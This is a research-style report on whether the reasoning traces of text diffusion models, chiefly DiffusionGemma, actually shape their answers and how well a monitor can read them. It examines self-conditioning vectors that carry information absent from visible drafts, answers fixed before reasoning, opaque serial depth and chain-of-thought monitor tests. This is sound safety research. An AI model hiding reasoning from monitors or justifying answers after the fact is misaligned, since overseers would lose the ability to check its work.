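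If the experiment found no difference between the versions, work by Jia and colleagues suggests a possible way to check whether it could have detected one. They trained autoregressive models with reinforcement learning, and in one variant they blocked attention from the answer to the prompt during the update. Across their set of such methods, their measures shifted towards greater reliance on the reasoning. A diffusion version could score the answer with the question masked and the trace visible, which is nearly the reverse of diffu-GRPO. If the edits affected a model trained this way and d1 similarly, the test would be too weak to detect a difference in reliance on the reasoning.

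### How difficulty and ceilings could mislead

The loss of accuracy from an edit can change even when the model's use of its reasoning doesn't. In another invented example, a model is tested on 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. Before training, it solves all the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones. After training, it still solves all the easy ones and now solves 30 of the hard ones. Both before and after training, an edit makes the model fail 10% of the easy problems and 80% of the hard problems that it would otherwise solve.

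| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the trace intact | 60 | 80 |
| Easy problems lost to the edit | 5 | 5 |
| Hard problems lost to the edit | 8 | 24 |
| Total loss | 13 points | 29 points |

The loss more than doubles, and as a share of the problems solved it rises from 22% to 36%. It grows only because the model now solves more of the problems on which the trace matters. On each kind of problem, the model depends on its trace exactly as much as before.

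Comparing only the 60 problems solved both times removes this error, since the loss is 13 each time. But 50 of those 60 are easy, and on easy problems the model can often get the right answer from the question whatever the trace contains. A change in how it uses reasoning on hard problems would be difficult to detect among the results on easy ones. The same risk applies to von Recum and colleagues' experiment, which used problems that nine models had all solved.

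Low accuracy also limits this measurement, because a model that solves 20% of a set can lose at most 20 points, even if every correct answer depends on the trace. A model that solves 80% would lose the same 20 points if only a quarter of its correct answers depended on the trace.

Some problems that the model fails could be useful here. If a trace contains one wrong number and leads to a wrong answer, the experimenter can correct the number and see whether the answer becomes right. The model had failed to reach the right answer from the question and its own text, so a high success rate from the question alone can't hide the correction's effect. Refilling the response without the correction would show how often the answer becomes right by chance.

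Results from easy and hard problems should also stay separate, because training could strengthen the direct path on easy problems and the use of reasoning on hard ones, and the two changes might cancel in an average. Researchers could group the problems by how often the original LLaDA solves them with the reasoning blank, and keep those groups for every later version. With 200 problems in a group, a difference of less than about ten percentage points between two versions could be due to chance.

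## DiffusionGemma, a large reasoning model examined step by step

Most of the diffusion models in these experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and can't change a token once they reveal it. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026, is about three times as large, can revise its text, and went through reinforcement learning before its release. Researchers have studied both its finished responses and what passes between its denoising steps.

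### From Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model with 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of which are active for each token. Gemma 4 already had a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before responding, and its training had included reinforcement learning. An autoregressive model therefore had considerable influence on DiffusionGemma's reasoning traces.

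Further training taught the network to repair 256-token blocks, called canvases, in which random tokens had replaced some of the originals. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the whole conversion used less than a tenth of Gemma 4's training tokens. The model soon learned to respond without thinking, but it took much longer to learn to reason coherently, and its early traces often broke down into stuttering or loops.

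DiffusionGemma writes a canvas as follows:

1. The canvas starts as 256 random tokens. The network reads it together with the prompt and any finished canvases, and gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position.
2. The sampler draws a token for each position and ranks the positions by entropy, from the most certain to the least.
3. It keeps the draws at the most certain positions until their entropies add up to more than 0.1, then puts new random tokens everywhere else. A position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler can keep at most one such position per step.
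4. It stops after 48 steps, or earlier if the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the network's favourite tokens are the same as in the previous step.

A canvas takes about 12 steps on average. Each step samples every position again, so a token that the sampler keeps at one step can change at the next. Once a canvas is finished, its text is fixed, as it is for d1's blocks, which are one-eighth as long.

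How much of the reasoning comes before the answer therefore depends on the length of the response.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 50.8% | 6,445 | 1,309 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 64.6% | 5,647 | 726 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1% | 60.6% | 7,534 | 1,847 |
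| GSM8K | 96.3% | 95.8% | 883 | 298 |

With thinking enabled, an average AIME response fills about 25 canvases, so nearly all the reasoning is fixed before the model starts the last one. A GSM8K response without thinking barely exceeds one canvas, so the model can develop the reasoning and the answer together.

Thinking adds 18 points on AIME and half a point on GSM8K. This difference would fit written reasoning mattering mainly on hard problems, but it could also come from the extra computation that longer responses get. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because even without thinking, 1,309 tokens leave plenty of room for a worked solution.

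### What passes between denoising steps

Besides its draft, DiffusionGemma carries a vector for each position into the next step. The self-conditioning vector is computed from what the network has just predicted there:

vector = Σ (probability of token) × (embedding of token)

An embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a token. The vector is an average of the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. At the next step, a small extra network transforms this vector and adds the result to the embedding of the token currently in the draft.

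Suppose the network gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4 at the answer's position. The entropy there is 0.67, so the sampler will probably reject the draw and write a random token, such as "violin". Someone reading the draft would see no sign of an answer, but the vector still carries a mixture of 8 and 9 into the next step, where it can affect the prediction at every position.

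A log of the visible tokens is therefore an incomplete record of DiffusionGemma's trajectory. In principle, the model could work on several candidate answers over many steps without any of them appearing in a draft.

### Training for reward and speed together

The second training stage combines reinforcement learning with sampler distillation, which trains a model to produce in a few denoising steps what would otherwise take many. The model first acts as its own teacher, generating responses with a generous step limit. A joint objective then trains it to earn higher reward and to reach its best outputs in fewer steps.

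The prompts are adapted from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning prompts and cover helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and following instructions, with and without thinking. The main text of the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives neither the reward formulas nor the loss. Unlike with diffu-GRPO, we therefore cannot tell how much of the trace is visible to the network when an update adjusts the answer, or whether any reward depends on the reasoning itself.

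The stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points, and the number of tokens written per pass from 5 to nearly 20. Part of the improvement is that the model finishes more of its answers. With a limit of 48 steps, the earlier version often began a sound line of reasoning and then repeated one token over and over.

Training also made the model's predictions more certain, so the sampler could keep more tokens at each step and stop sooner. As a result, the trajectories used in training became shorter and shorter. Google DeepMind's team found that training was worth continuing after the reward levelled off, because the model kept getting faster.

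This could weaken the link between reasoning and answer within a canvas. If the network's prediction of the answer becomes certain at step 3 instead of step 10, the draft contains less reasoning that could shape it. Distillation may add to this effect because it trains the network to predict the outcome of a long process from its early stages. Both points are inferences from the description of the method. They also matter less in long responses, where the model conditions its answer on all the earlier canvases.

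### The necessity argument and opaque serial depth

A readable trace would be more reassuring if the model could solve hard problems only by writing out its reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that autoregressive models are limited in this way. During one pass, information moves only from the first layer towards the last, so a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows must therefore rely on the written text.

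The argument applies only to problems that need many consecutive stages. The flag problem needs four, since the network can compute the two products at the same time, then a sum, a subtraction and a division. A network with dozens of layers may well be able to do this without writing out the steps.

Opaque serial depth measures how many consecutive steps of computation a model could do without people being able to read its state. The method represents the model as a circuit whose parts each combine at most two numbers, then finds the longest path between points where people can read the state. Operations done in parallel count as one step, so adding eight numbers has a depth of 3. The circuit can add them in pairs, leaving four numbers, then two, then one.

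For a diffusion model, the result depends on whether the states between denoising steps count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates it under both assumptions for a context of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
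| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The longest silent stretch is a single denoising step if the states are readable, and all 48 steps if they aren't. For the 12 to 16 steps that the model normally takes, Engels and colleagues estimate a depth about a third of the table's last figure, but still more than nine times Gemma 4's. These figures are upper limits on the silent computation that the design permits, and the model may use far less.

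Even the worst case is limited, because the self-conditioning vectors reset to zero at the start of each canvas and only the finished text carries over. In a 25-canvas response, any calculation that continues from one canvas to the next has to pass through text that a reader can see.

Within a canvas, the necessity argument shows at most that a long calculation must pass through readable drafts. A draft can contain tokens that the finished trace does not, so the argument supports reading the trajectory more than reading the trace. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a readable state is a snapshot of part of a computation and need not explain the algorithm. An autoregressive model's trace often does explain it, because the model learned from people who wrote out their reasoning in order. The same researchers warn that text diffusion models may lose this property even if their opaque serial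 depth is similar.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues' *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) would not count DiffusionGemma's states as readable. They want a rule that developers can apply before training a model. Under their rule, a state is readable only if it consists of tokens that got their meaning from pretraining, and if nothing in the design makes the model treat those tokens as another kind of data. LLaDA and Dream meet this standard because only tokens and masks move between their steps, but DiffusionGemma does not, because its vectors blend tokens in a way that has no counterpart in ordinary text.

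They also consider a stricter rule that would limit how much text a model may write per pass, allowing one token or one sentence but not 10,000 tokens. It could exclude LLaDA as well. They mention this rule because they suspect that any text diffusion model will reason less legibly than an autoregressive one.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. A developer choosing an architecture needs a rule based on the design, because the model's vectors don't exist yet. DiffusionGemma has been released, so an experiment on what its vectors carry is better evidence than a classification of its design.

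### Reducing the vectors to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues ran such an experiment. When computing the self-conditioning vector after each step, they kept only the most probable tokens at each position and set the scores of all the others to one constant, chosen so that the probabilities of the kept tokens stayed the same. They then compared the restricted model with the original on programming, competition mathematics and science questions.

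Keeping only the top 8 tokens out of a vocabulary of 262,000, or only tokens with a probability above 0.03, was enough to match the original's performance. Anything else the vectors might contain was therefore unnecessary on these benchmarks.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the surviving tokens are readable. They collected these tokens from responses to 800 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and checked whether each one matched a final token at the same position or within ten positions, or was close in meaning to such a token. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens met one of these criteria even in the first steps, so most of what the model passes forward is evidently a prediction of its final text.

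The top-8 result was less clear. Late in denoising, the network assigns nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven are close to arbitrary, and many matched nothing nearby. These unmatched tokens are probably noise, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

Several gaps remain even with the stricter threshold:

- The vectors keep the exact probabilities of the surviving tokens. A 60–40 split and a 70–30 split between 8 and 9 look alike in a list of tokens, but the network can tell them apart.
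- The match in meaning is generous, since it accepts any of the 50 nearest tokens to the final one at any of 21 positions. That is still at most about 1,000 tokens in 262,000, so chance alone would produce few matches.
- The test of performance used hard reasoning problems, while the tokens came from ordinary chat. The unexplained tokens could be more common, or matter more, on hard problems.
- An average over benchmarks can hide particular questions on which the restriction does harm.

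In the original tests, stronger restrictions lowered accuracy. A follow-up by other researchers traced much of this loss to the sampler, because the restricted model tended to get stuck repeating one token. With 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and a stricter limit on entropy, the model largely kept its accuracy using only the most probable token at each position. This suggests that typical reasoning hardly needs the less probable tokens in the vectors.

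In the follow-up, the researchers also looked for cases where the alternatives do matter. In one, the model had to give any letter and then the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, it chose G and then J. The researchers then added some probability for H at the first position, without making it the most likely letter. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H, even though the visible first letter was still G.

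The model could also shift several added letters at once more often than chance. It showed no such effect when asked to multiply or take an absolute value, so the ability may be limited to simple shifts. In another case, the model began a palindrome about falling leaves and then switched to "all for one and one for all". Removing the second phrase's probability from the vectors early prevented the switch.

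These results show that the vectors can affect an answer while the draft shows something else. But in each case the vectors held a mixture of ordinary words that a researcher could read, and the follow-up found no sign of complex reasoning that people couldn't interpret.

### Answers that change as the reasoning fills in

Readable states also let researchers watch an answer form. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before the reasoning, as in the earlier experiments with LLaDA and Dream.

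At step 3, the predictions were split evenly between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence.

The order of events suggests that the reasoning corrected the answer. The squares run from 20² = 400 to 28² = 784, so there are nine if 400 counts and eight if it doesn't. The first answer may have been a near miss that writing out the endpoints helped to correct. However, nobody tested whether the answer would have changed without the reasoning, and three more passes over the question might have been enough.

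The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a similar example with thinking turned off. Asked to put the answer first, Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the calculation and then corrected its answer to −25. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, then moved to −15 and settled on −25 within five steps. Its finished response contains neither wrong answer, so a reader can't tell from it that the answer changed.

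Such corrections don't always happen. Engels and colleagues also saw the model lock in an early answer before the reasoning had settled, and the answer rarely changed after that. This was common when a new answer would have had a different number of tokens, which would have shifted all the text after it, but it also happened in other cases. They suggest that the model can correct an answer only while it is still uncertain about it. If so, training that makes the model certain sooner could make lock-in more frequent, though they did not test this.

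So even if the model can revise an answer, later reasoning may not affect it. The log of a given response can show whether the answer changed after the reasoning appeared.

The "Gold" task shows the opposite problem, in which something that affected the result is missing from the finished text. The model had to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, and replace any final 3 in a term with "Gold". In the sequence 5, 8, 13, 21, for example, it would write 13 as "1Gold" but would still need the 13 to calculate 21.

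When DiffusionGemma succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms had settled. Sometimes "Gold" remained the second or third most probable token and never replaced the 3, which may be another case of lock-in.

An experimenter who edited only the finished text would miss the digit the model had used and might conclude that the later terms came directly from the prompt. In this task, a reader can recover the missing digit from the rule, but if a model used an intermediate result and then overwrote it for some other reason, a reader would have no such way to detect it.

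The model also determines other features of the text out of written order. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after a single step that nearly everything beyond position 55 would be blank, and the final response had 50 tokens, so the length was largely settled before the words. In programming tasks, the model tended to write the main loop before the variables and comments that come above it.

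These are selected examples. Engels and colleagues say it is still an open question how often each behaviour occurs and how often the model chooses an answer first and justifies it afterwards.

### Scrambling the reasoning

The follow-up study began to answer the last of these questions. It used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic and multi-step chains. The researchers replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, held those tokens in place at every denoising step, and recorded how often the answer changed. They compared the results with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning in place.

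On harder problems, scrambling changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later in normal runs. The answer's positions became certain before the reasoning did when scrambling had little effect, but only after it when scrambling had a large effect. DiffusionGemma seems to justify easy answers after the fact and work out hard ones in the reasoning text. Jia and Mu found a similar pattern in autoregressive models.

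This experiment comes closer than any other here to testing the reasoning trace of a diffusion model trained with reinforcement learning. But like the random-token edits to LLaDA's drafts, it can't show that the answer depends on the meaning of the reasoning. Answers to hard problems may also be more likely to change under any disturbance. Replacing one number with another, as in the intervention tests described earlier, would settle both points.

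### Monitorability compared with Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also used a public collection of tests to measure how much another language model, acting as a monitor, can learn from DiffusionGemma's finished output. In one kind of test, the experimenters change the prompt in a way that alters DiffusionGemma's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect this from the response. In another, every solution must use one of a few known methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of at least one.

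DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 got similar scores. The comparison left out five sets of prompts on which at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change. It also left out the only public set that checks for misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible coding task, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. The comparison therefore can't show whether a monitor would catch DiffusionGemma misbehaving.

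DiffusionGemma's traces were shorter than Gemma 4's on every test. Longer traces are usually easier to monitor, so this difference probably put DiffusionGemma at a disadvantage. Engels and colleagues could not control trace length for either model.

A more serious limitation is that the responses spanned many canvases. Reasoning from one canvas to the next is sequential, much as in Gemma 4, so the tests mostly measured DiffusionGemma where it is least like a diffusion model. But the behaviour in the "Gold" task happens within a canvas. Tests with reasoning of fewer than 256 tokens would show whether monitorability falls within a canvas. A future model with larger canvases could do all its reasoning in one.

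A high score also wouldn't show that the trace produces the answer, since a justification written afterwards can be just as informative to a monitor. A monitor for a diffusion model could also read the intermediate predictions, which might reveal the order in which the answer and the reasoning formed. Engels and colleagues suggest this could even make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones, though the monitor would have far more to read.

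### What more reinforcement learning might change

Engels and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are easy to read partly because the model computes them as averages of token embeddings. A different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes, might make the vectors much harder to interpret.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such a warning. A model's tokens mean roughly what people take them to mean because the model learned to predict human text. Rewarding the model for solving problems adds an incentive to use tokens in whatever way produces correct answers. They argue that pretraining has so far shaped reasoning text more than these rewards have, but that this could change as developers do more reinforcement learning.

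Sheffield and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to harm the readability of reasoning more in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones, since diffusion models reason across the whole text at once and their intermediate drafts already tend to look garbled. Their measure could not detect this harm, because it deliberately excludes reinforcement learning and depends only on a model's design and general training recipe. A token-only model like LLaDA would keep its low score even if reinforcement learning made its drafts unreadable.

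None of these papers tests the prediction. DiffusionGemma remains fairly readable after reinforcement learning, which is mildly reassuring, but it's unclear how much reinforcement learning it had, and the same stage also trained it for speed. Engels and colleagues compare the released model with Gemma 4, which differs from it in both design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind has the version of DiffusionGemma from just before the reinforcement learning stage. Running the vector restriction and the scrambling test on both that version and the released one would come much closer to isolating the effect, although it still couldn't separate reinforcement learning from distillation.

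### The Mercury models

Diffusion models that reason are also available commercially. Inception sells access to Mercury 2, released in February 2026, and Mercury 3, released in October. According to the company's own figures in its announcement, *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury and runs at 1,068 tokens per second. The announcement covers benchmark scores, prices and customers' experiences, but not whether the reasoning affects the answers.

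The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* includes Google DeepMind's external evaluation of Mercury 2. On AIME 2026, Mercury 2 scored 82.5% at medium reasoning effort and 91.7% at high effort, compared with 69.1% for DiffusionGemma. Across seven benchmarks, high effort about tripled Mercury 2's average output length, from 1,222 tokens to 3,882, so the gain from higher effort is open to the same doubt as d1's gains with length.

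It is unclear whether anyone outside Inception has tested Mercury's traces. Mercury 2's weights are closed, so outsiders can't restart generation from an edited draft or determine when the answer appeared unless Inception gives them access to the intermediate steps.
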